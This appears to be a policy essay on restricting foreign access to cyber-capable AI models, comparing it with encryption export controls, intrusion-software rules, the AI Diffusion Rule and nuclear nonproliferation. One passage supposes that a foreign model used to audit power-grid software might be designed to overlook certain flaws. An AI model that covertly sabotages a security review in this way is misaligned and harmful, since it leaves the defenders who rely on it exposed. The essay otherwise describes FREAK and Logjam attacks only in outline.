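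It matters more to third countries. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. A state that gives up on Washington and turns to Chinese suppliers must therefore estimate q for China too. So far the signs are fairly reassuring. Exporters have had to register some technology transfers since 16 October, but Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

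### What American allies have said and done

Allied leaders reacted to the June order much as the inequality predicts, at least in what they said. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the dangers of relying on American models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly argued that allies won't adopt a model if Washington keeps restricting it without warning.

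The clearest statement of a plan to build came from A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. He told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and, speaking as if for them, added, "We'll build around what we can't." He may well be right about what governments were thinking, but Cohere has a commercial interest in the claim because it wants to sell them the alternative.

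European officials were more cautious. The Commission was still seeking closer talks with Anthropic in July, though Regnier added that the EU's own laws were "not up for negotiation". Like the Emirati request for a say in the controls, the Commission's effort to seek talks was an attempt to raise q, not an announcement that Europe would stop depending on it. President Trump told Axios that America was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially, remarks unlikely to make allies feel secure about access.

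Most of what allies have done since then suggests that they are relying on US models rather than building their own. ENISA still took Mythos 5 in September, and NATO and several national agencies signed up for OpenAI's Daybreak. One of those agencies was from France, which is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models.

This doesn't prove that allies are unconcerned about the June order. An agency can apply for Daybreak in weeks and leave at any time, whereas a competitive model takes years to build, so half a year of behaviour is better evidence of whether allies will use Daybreak than of whether they will build their own models. Using two American suppliers also raises q a little, since one may stay available when the other doesn't, as happened in June.

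Some of the AI projects that allies now talk about also predate the order. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", in February 2025. Canada agreed in December 2024 to put up to 240 million Canadian dollars into computing capacity for Cohere. Mistral was founded in 2023. Leaders who cite the June cut-off to defend these projects today may be sincere, but it can't have caused them, only made them bigger or faster or saved them from being cancelled.

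### Countries that can download instead of building

For the small state in the first table, the realistic alternative to an American model is a Chinese one. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models have gained ground abroad since early 2025 because they are cheap and have kept improving. In October, after the US government barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, experts in Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026) predicted that the ban would not curb the models' global reach. A state-run newspaper published the article, so the prediction is unsurprising, but the price difference gives it some support.

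AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at its 32-step network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so these costs aren't directly comparable. But on shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. For a health ministry that wants to scan its own billing software, a saving of that size could easily outweigh a few months' lag in ability.

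A state can use K3.1 Pro cheaply and still depend on others, though. The model has around 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights fill about 3 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold, so running the model privately takes several servers full of such chips. A ministry without them will rent access from Moonshot or another host, so it could again be cut off, and it would be sending its source code to the host. A ministry with the hardware is in a very secure position because, as AISI points out, a provider can't change or retire a model that the user runs.

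A Chinese model used to check a power grid's software might also be designed to overlook certain flaws. An excluded state couldn't easily rule this out, but it could run a second model from another country on the same code and compare the findings, which is sensible anyway.

### Would these states have built anyway?

The timing counts against exclusion as the main reason China builds its own models. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By June 2026, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published before Glasswing, had already found that the overall gap between open and closed models had been narrowing for two years. GLM-5.2 appeared two months after Glasswing began, too soon for the programme to have had much effect on its training.

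The gap has roughly held since then, but exclusion may still have had an effect. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually big jumps, so developers who stayed the same distance behind had to speed up too. They may have done so because Beijing urged them on, or because the methods behind those jumps were becoming widely known. We can't tell which from the test scores.

A state that wants to build its own models is still limited by the chips it can get. American controls on the best AI chips have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. If Moonshot already uses every chip it can get, a more worried Chinese government can only change how Moonshot uses them. The only public example of such a change, removing cyber data from K3.1 Pro, was a move away from cyber capability. European developers are short of chips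 too. In terms of the inequality, chip controls discourage building by raising C, while cutting off access to models encourages it by lowering q. Washington was doing both to China, and in June it also cut off its allies' access to models.

In October, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson attributed the rise of China's AI companies to long-term basic research and sustained investment, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The spokesperson was answering American accusations of trade-secret theft and had every reason to stress honest work. But the spokesperson did not claim that American restrictions had backfired by spurring this growth, even though the occasion was well suited to it.

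It is still unclear whether exclusion pushes allies to build their own models. Budgets would be the most useful evidence. If exclusion matters, governments should have added money after 12 June to what they had already planned, and officials should have cited the cut-off as a reason in internal papers at the time, rather than in a speech a year later. The projects they chose would also help show their motives. A government reacting to the loss of Mythos would fund models and tools that find software flaws, while one continuing an industrial policy from 2025 would fund data centres and a national chatbot.

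Comparing countries is hard because the order applied to every foreign country on the same day, leaving no unaffected group. A researcher could instead compare governments that had depended heavily on American models with those that had hardly used them. Suppose the first group raised its spending on domestic AI by 40% over the following year and the second by 30%. The cut-off would then explain perhaps 10 percentage points of the first group's increase, and general excitement about AI would explain the rest.

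Checking whether governments lost interest in building their own models once access came back would be less informative. Those that kept building might always have intended to, or might no longer have believed access would last.

Based on this evidence, exclusion looks for now like a minor reason for China to build its own models and an unproven one for allies, but I would be wrong if such budgets turned up.

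### How open weights limit exclusion

The first inequality assumed that a state which loses access has nothing. Since November it has had K3.1 Pro. Let f be the share of V that a state can get from a downloaded model, which nobody can take back. A state that relies on American access now gets V if the access lasts and fV if it doesn't, so building is better only if

C < (1 − q)(1 − f)V

In the earlier example of the ally, V is €10 billion, C is €3 billion and q falls to 60% after the cut-off. Without a downloadable model, the ally would pay up to €4 billion to build its own. If a free downloadable model gives it 70% of V, it would pay only €1.2 billion, which is less than C, so it goes back to relying on American access. Even if it were certain to lose that access, it would only break even by building. At a q of 60%, it builds only if the free model is worth less than a quarter of V to it.

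That last case is plausible. A government that refuses to let a Chinese model near its power grid has a low f, however well the model scores. States with fewer scruples or less money have little reason to build their own models when they can use open-weight ones, and exclusion pushes them towards Moonshot and DeepSeek instead.

Exclusion also denies an enemy less when open-weight models are available. The August framework exempts open models, and it would have little influence over Chinese developers anyway. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said the system depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and that "China doesn't care about that." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

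The US government can also act against Chinese developers by putting them on the Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before supplying them. An interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). The government can also tell Americans not to use the models, as it told its civilian agencies in October. A listing might slow DeepSeek's next model, but neither measure stops a ministry in Jakarta or a ransomware gang from running weights already on its own machines.

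When Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks wrote, "The rest of the world won't play by our rules," in a post quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. He was arguing for looser rules at home. His point is at least as good an argument for giving more friendly defenders early access, because an American access list can keep a given level of capability from outsiders for only about five months, and the hospitals and utilities left off the list go without it for those same months.

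The list still matters for the newest models. In the autumn, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network far better defended than the ones on which the Chinese model K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5. A defender with only K3.1 Pro would miss any flaws that Astra can find and K3.1 Pro can't. How long that stays true depends partly on whether China's final rules stop its companies from publishing their best weights. If they did, American exclusion would last longer, f would fall for everyone else, and more states would find it worth paying to build their own models.

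## What do export controls on security technology teach?

Since the 1990s, the US government has tried several times to let some foreigners use a security technology while keeping it from others. Limits on exported encryption weakened American websites as well as foreign ones, and controls on hacking tools nearly stopped researchers from reporting flaws across borders. A later exception for such tools is the closest match to today's access programmes. Its criteria are public, and it covers banks and hospitals even in China but excludes many national response teams. The most recent attempt, a 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights, offended allies and was never enforced.

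### Export-grade encryption

Until the end of 1996, the United States regulated encryption software as a munition. Americans and Canadians could use it at any strength, but companies had to weaken their products to sell them abroad without a slow individual licence. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to products with secret keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys in American browsers were vastly stronger. The export limit was 512 bits for the public keys that a browser and a server use to agree on a secret.

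Because of US export controls, Netscape and Microsoft each shipped a browser with strong encryption at home and a weaker "export-grade" version abroad. The export versions used 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a message encrypted with a key of that length in three and a half hours, using about 250 computers.

By then President Clinton had moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13026, in which he held that these exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls that apply whenever a technology has a sensitive capability from those that apply only when it adds to what an adversary can already get. Clinton's order was of the first kind. In 1999, researchers at George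 Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, many of which would probably have existed without the American limits.

The government allowed some foreign users stronger encryption before others. From 1997, a foreign bank could get a special certificate for its website that made export-grade browsers switch to 128-bit encryption when they connected. In 1998, officials made similar exceptions for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and for insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in several dozen countries. In January 2000, they dropped most of the limits for private users. According to Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions*, the current encryption exception lets companies classify many products themselves and sell them to governments as well as private customers.

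The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s did not fully settle whether the government can control intangible code, though Hoefer writes that the debates after them did. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Officials also changed course before a final ruling in Legion's lawsuit this summer.

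### FREAK and Logjam

Website operators kept export-grade options switched on so that older foreign browsers could still connect, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this.

A browser opening a secure connection sends the server a list of the encryption methods it accepts. In the FREAK attack, someone on the same network altered that list to request an export-grade key. Servers that still offered such keys replied with a 512-bit key, and because of a bug, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted it even though they had requested a stronger one. Computing the private half of such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who broke it once could read or alter many visitors' connections.

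Logjam did much the same to Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret. This time the flaw was in the protocol, so even browsers without bugs were at risk. After a week of calculations on one 512-bit number, the researchers could break a connection that used it in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used that number, this work exposed about 7% of the secure sites among the web's million most popular sites.

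Fifteen years after Washington gave up most of its encryption export controls, they were still putting at risk the Americans they were meant to protect. American servers had to work with the weakened foreign browsers, which left even the NSA's public website vulnerable to the FREAK attack. Keeping the strongest AI models for friendly defenders carries a similar risk, because an attack through a small foreign supplier can spread to companies around the world, as NotPetya did.

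### Wassenaar's controls on intrusion software

The 41 states that belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2013 agreed on lists of sensitive goods and controlled exports of those goods under their own laws. In December 2013, after repressive governments were found to have European spyware, the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

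The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. They left the software itself off the list so that nobody would break the law by crossing a border with an infected laptop. The word "technology" caused most of the trouble, because it can include an explanation of how to exploit a flaw.

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's firewall. To convince the company, the researcher sends a working exploit and a description of how it gets past the firewall's defences. A spyware maker would want the same description. The controls exempted published information, so the researcher might need a licence to warn the company privately but not to publish the exploit.

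The Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, even allies such as Britain, with a presumption of denial for products that had or supported zero-day exploits. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues in many countries. HP cited the way Japan had applied the controls when it withdrew that year from a Tokyo hacking contest where researchers revealed phone flaws to the manufacturers.

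The department never finalized the proposal. In 2016 the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate, and its delegation included security researchers, among them Katie Moussouris. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", meaning work with whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw, and for "cyber incident response", meaning sharing the information needed to deal with an attack.

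The controls probably did little against the spyware trade in the meantime. Italy, a member, gave the Milan company Hacking Team a licence in 2015 to sell to many countries at once, and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked emails exposed the company's customers. Security researchers, however, faced four years of uncertainty. The 2017 exemptions seem like the right fix because they depend on the purpose of an exchange and who receives it. Mythos Preview's report on OpenBSD included a demonstration exploit, and sending such a report to the maintainers is clearly disclosure.

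### How licence exception ACE works

The United States adopted the renegotiated controls in October 2021. The Commerce Department justified them on the grounds that the controlled items could help people spy on or disrupt networks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. The department also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which took effect with the controls on 7 March 2022. Exporters who meet its conditions can ship a controlled tool without applying for a licence. DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule Commerce cybersecurity controls were years in the making* (2021) connects the exception to the objections of 2015 and describes its purpose as allowing legitimate work such as research and incident response.

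ACE combines the recipient's country, the kind of organisation it is and what it will do with the tool. The countries come from lists that American export law uses for many goods. Group E covers embargoed countries and those that Washington considers sponsors of terrorism, such as Cuba and Iran. Group D covers countries that raise other concerns, with separate lists for national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) and missile technology (D:4), and for arms embargoes (D:5). The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, works like this:

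1. If the destination is in Group E, the exception is unavailable.
2. The exporter asks whether the recipient is a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user". This means a foreign subsidiary of an American company, a bank or other financial firm, an insurer, or a civilian health institution. None of these counts as a government body, even if a state owns it.
3. Any other recipient that performs a government function is a "government end user". So is a utility or transport company if a government holds at least 25% of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. In any Group D country, ACE refuses government end users, apart from narrow exceptions for a few friendly places.
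4. ACE also refuses private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries, unless they get favourable treatment or the export is for disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident. Favourable treatment covers intrusion tools but not equipment for watching internet traffic.
5. Whoever the recipient is, the exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

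Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) lists the friendly places in the third step as Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national response teams can receive controlled tools to handle incidents, disclose flaws or support investigations. Their police and courts can receive "digital artifacts" (traces an attacker left on a computer) if the victim was a favoured user, such as a bank. The first version of the rule appeared to let anyone in those places receive such traces, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022). The Commerce Department narrowed it in May 2022.

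### A Shanghai bank and a national response team

Suppose an American company sells a tool that builds exploits and delivers them to a network so that the network's owner can test its defences. One customer is a state-owned bank in Shanghai. The other is one of the four applicants compared earlier, the response team from a country of 80 million that belongs to no alliance. Assume that this country is on the missile-technology list, D:4, and isn't one of the three friendly exceptions.

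| Check | State-owned bank in Shanghai | National response team |
|---|---|---|
| Is the country in Group E? | No | No |
| Does the user get favourable treatment? | Yes, as a bank | No |
| Is it a government end user? | No, despite its owner | Yes |
| Is the country in Group D? | Yes, D:1 and D:5 | Yes, D:4 |
| Does the exporter expect unauthorised use? | No | No |
| Result | Can receive the tool | Needs a licence |

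The bank can receive the tool even though its country is under an American arms embargo, subject to other export rules such as those on blacklisted companies. The response team does only defensive work but has to wait for a licence, whereas a Taiwanese team could receive the same tool to respond to an incident. The team waiting for a licence can still receive flaw reports, because the regulation points to a separate exclusion for technology exchanged for disclosure or incident response, but that exclusion doesn't cover the tool itself.

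One reason to treat government teams and banks differently is that a government team may have close ties to an intelligence service and pass the tool along, while a bank has its own money to protect. But a state-owned Chinese bank can come under pressure to do the same, which weakens the distinction. The list of favoured users closely resembles the 1998 encryption list, and officials probably carried it over. The list made more sense for encryption, because a bank can hardly use encryption to break into anything.

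More strangely, a wholly state-owned hospital in a D:4 country can receive the tool, while a water company with 25% state ownership can't. The small Portuguese water utility would qualify under ACE whoever owned it, because Portugal is in none of these groups. The utility's main weakness was its ability to keep the tool safe, which ACE's criteria don't cover.

It is doubtful whether ACE would cover a cyber-capable model. The controls apply to software "specially designed" or modified to generate or deliver intrusion software. Mythos Preview's skill at this came from general gains in coding and reasoning, so Anthropic could argue that the model doesn't meet the definition. A specialised model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber fits it more closely. ACE still has a large advantage over this year's lists of trusted partners as a way of choosing users, because a hospital in Jakarta can read the rule and work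 out whether it qualifies.

ACE's benefits are hard to judge. It has caused nothing like the uproar of 2015, which suggests that defenders can work under it. It could not have stopped the best-known spyware sales, because it governs exports of American items and the sellers were mostly foreign. In November 2021 the Commerce Department had to use a different power, the Entity List, against the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group.

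### The AI Diffusion Rule's three groups

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule for AI chips and model weights, which it presented as a way to spread AI through secure channels (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule's supplement lists 18 places with nearly unrestricted access: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The figures in the table come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the text of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

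| Group | Advanced chips | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 allies | No cap | Their companies could hold them in secure facilities |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 advanced chips per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Presumption of denial for their companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

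The middle group had other ways to get chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 didn't count towards the cap, and a company that met strict security conditions could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years. The group had no similar way to get the weights. A Polish company could not expect a licence to hold them, however well it guarded its servers, although a French company could store them in a suitably secure data centre in Poland.

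The rule was much less strict about using a model than about holding one. Its conditions for approved data centres stated that giving customers remote access to AI models was not prohibited, so a hospital in Warsaw could have sent prompts to a model like any other customer. The weights control also exempted permanent employees of any nationality at companies based in the United States or the 18 allies. The letter of June 2026 did nearly the opposite on both remote access and employees.

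Under another provision, BIS would not have controlled a model trained with less computation than it took to match the most capable model with published weights. Each strong open-weight release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. In Hoefer's terms, this is an incremental-risk approach. It avoids one mistake of the encryption rules, which for years restricted products that foreigners could buy elsewhere.

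### Allies in the middle group

The list of 18 allies included ten European Union members and left out the other 17, Science|Business reported in *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states were among those left out, although all five belong to NATO. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that EU members and NATO allies were treated unequally. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

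Two European commissioners also objected. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Virkkunen used almost the same words 17 months later, after the June order. By then she was also citing the dispute as a reason to adopt laws that would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, according to AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

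The American reasoning had some merit. The White House said the favoured allies had strong protections for technology and interests aligned with its own, and smugglers do look for countries with weak customs enforcement. But the rule gave excluded allies little idea of how to join the top group. An agreement with the United States could double a country's chip cap but left the country in the middle group. An Estonian official could reasonably conclude that NATO membership and good security were not enough to qualify.

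### When the rule ended

Companies had to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two or three days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Later accounts disagree about whether the announcement rescinded the rule, and Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded from that point.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the body that audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The department had published two versions of its announcement, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. It told the auditors that the second was right and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The auditors also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the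 department should have sent to Congress.

This left exporters in an odd position for 18 months. In June 2025 Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, said "Either fix it or don't" and that she would have advised companies to follow the published text, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case, so companies that relied on the announcement still faced some risk.

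The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after the administration abandoned it in May 2025. The repeal notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that nobody ever enforced the rule. BIS removed the entry for model weights. It kept a few parts of the rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

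That entry was therefore still in the published regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June. It would have been little use to him, since it covered model weights and his letter was mostly about access. But a foreign government trying to learn the American position on AI models that month could not have relied on the published rule, because officials had promised to ignore it and were enforcing a secret letter.

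The Diffusion Rule never operated, so it can't show whether sorting countries into three groups keeps technology from adversaries. It is better evidence that a ranking of allies causes offence as soon as officials publish it, and that a new administration can drop the ranking before it does any good.

### What changes when the developer keeps the weights

Export controls work best on things that someone has to hand over once. Hoefer observes that they fit badly with a service anyone can use at any time. The November 2026 rule deals with this for chips by attaching conditions to the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will rent out a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is roughly 760 of the chips the Diffusion Rule used as its measure. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote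 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows, but does not entirely overturn, the old position that remote use is not an export. The same method would not cover Mythos on a server in Virginia, because no chip leaves the country.

The rule also makes it harder for countries to stop depending on American access. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for companies with a headquarters or parent company in the United States. An Indonesian ministry that wanted to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own new American chips would now need the US government's permission for the chips.

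Remote access solves a problem that ACE leaves open. An American company can't take back an exploit tool once it has shipped it, so it has to decide in advance whether to trust the recipient. The developer of a hosted model can close the recipient's account, which should make it easier to admit a borderline case such as the non-aligned response team, perhaps for 30 days at first. But, as the June order showed, the developer's ability to close the account also makes access less dependable for the team.

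Logging helps with ACE's fifth check, on unauthorised use. The developer of a hosted model can record every request, whereas a company that sells software learns little about its use after the sale, and nuclear suppliers depend on inspectors. The Diffusion Rule already required approved data centres to limit how fast data could leave their systems, so that nobody could extract the weights, and to log how people used those systems. With similar records, OpenAI could see whether the response team was testing its own country's tax system or a neighbour's. But the log would also list the tax system's unpatched flaws, and American officials can order the company to hand over data on its servers, so a team that worries about the NSA might reasonably refuse the account.

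Weakened export-grade encryption stayed on some servers long after export rules were relaxed, and giving outsiders a weaker AI model would repeat only part of that problem. OpenAI or Anthropic can replace such a model overnight, so it won't linger on old servers. But the software that outsiders check with it will last much longer, with whatever flaws the model missed.

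## What do nuclear nonproliferation and other refusals of technology teach?

In 1946 the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which had helped it build the first bomb. Six years later Britain exploded its own. Britain had wanted the bomb since 1941, so the refusal probably affected how it got one more than whether it did. Europe's satellite navigation system is a better example of an ally building its own technology because it disliked depending on the United States. The later nuclear record suggests that suppliers have most influence over countries that keep needing something from them.

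### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that an atomic bomb was feasible and urged the government to get one as fast as it could. The historian Andrew Brown describes Britain as the first state to decide to acquire the weapon. At that point two leading American science advisers were still asking whether their country should continue the research. The American project soon became far larger than Britain's, and British scientists worked on it from 1943. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

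Congress ended that cooperation, mostly without knowing about the promise. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, after nearly a year of drafts and negotiation, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. An early draft included a section meant to let scientific information circulate freely, but Congress dropped it as suspicion of the Soviet Union grew, according to a history from Y-12, the American nuclear plant in Oak Ridge. According to a FutureLearn course page, mistrust of Britain was another motive, including a fear that the British might build their own bomb, which they later did.

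Historians generally don't think the act caused the British bomb. Clement Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the act. A small group of ministers secretly and formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested it off Australia in October 1952. Margaret Gowing, the project's official historian, thought the decision was almost instinctive, because ministers assumed a great power had to have one. But the American refusal gave them another argument. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues in 1946 that he never wanted a successor to be talked down to by an American secretary of state as he had been.

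Sharing might still have changed what Britain built. In 1949 the two governments discussed having the United States make most of the bombs and allocate some to Britain. The talks collapsed in early 1950, after Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had joined the American project as a member of the British team, so secrets had leaked through the ally. If the plan had worked, Britain would probably have had a smaller weapons industry and more American bombs, but it would still have been a nuclear power.

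Cooperation resumed in 1958, a year after Britain's first hydrogen bomb tests. Congress amended the act so that the government could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, which in practice meant Britain. The amendment gave other allies an incentive to build a bomb on their own so that they could qualify for American help. An AI policy that gave the best access only to countries with strong models of their own would likewise encourage other countries to build them.

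### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave countries without nuclear weapons something in return for not acquiring them. Under Article I, the states that already have nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over or help others make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or accept them. Article III requires those members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked inspection body, check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV protects every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The weapon states also promise, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament, and other members have complained for decades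 about how little they have done.

Only five countries count as nuclear-weapon states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the category to those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The deal is unequal, but nearly every country has accepted it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Calling the arrangement a "bargain" can make it sound more voluntary than it was. In a 2015 discussion published by ISSF, an online forum on security studies, historians treated the bargain as too simple a story and stressed that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Dalton (2026) similarly describes an American policy that combined international institutions with stronger alliances and domestic laws, often in cooperation with Moscow. West Germany and Japan gave up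 the option of nuclear weapons while American forces were defending them.

Countries also use force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons (Belfer Center, 2025). The record therefore can't show how well an offer of peaceful technology works alone, since most countries that accepted it were also getting protection or facing threats.

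### The suppliers' club and its exception for India

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had provided heavy water for the reactor. Alarmed exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for sales. At first, members asked only for inspection of what they sold. In 1978, the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, wherever the equipment came from. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

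The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel India's power station at Tarapur for 30 years, but the 1978 law stopped the shipments, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s. India kept its reactors running without accepting inspection of its other nuclear facilities. The Indian government must have seen the halt as proof that an American contract could change after signing, much as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026.

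In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell nuclear technology to India without the full inspections it required of every other country outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The Bush administration had pressed hard for the exception because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It didn't have to give up its weapons or sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

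Critics said the exception put alliance above the rule, because India got the treaty's main commercial benefit without making its central promise. Supporters replied that India already had the bomb, had a good record of not exporting the technology, and was letting inspectors into more reactors than before. They had a decent case about India itself, but the precedent was harder to limit to India. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and didn't get it. China then agreed to sell Pakistan two more power reactors and justified the sale as part of an older deal.

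Political preference shaped nuclear trade long before 2008. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements to learn why suppliers help some countries and not others. Suppliers mostly helped their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. Concern about proliferation explained very little. Technology exporters are therefore behaving fairly ordinarily when they give alliances so much weight in this year's AI access lists.

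### Does nuclear help lead to nuclear weapons?

Using the same data, Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help between 1950 and 2000 were more likely to begin weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk. Case studies of India and Pakistan supported this finding. Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance was "proliferation-proof" and urged suppliers to reconsider.

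Cause and effect may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements that bring in reactors and trained physicists. Four scholars replied the next year in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation to a much narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If Kroenig is right, a supplier can train engineers with little risk of proliferation as long as it withholds those designs and that technology.

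Nicholas Miller made the most detailed challenge in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted power reactors rather than agreements, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. The table compares countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction with those that had none.

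| | No reactor | Reactor operating or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

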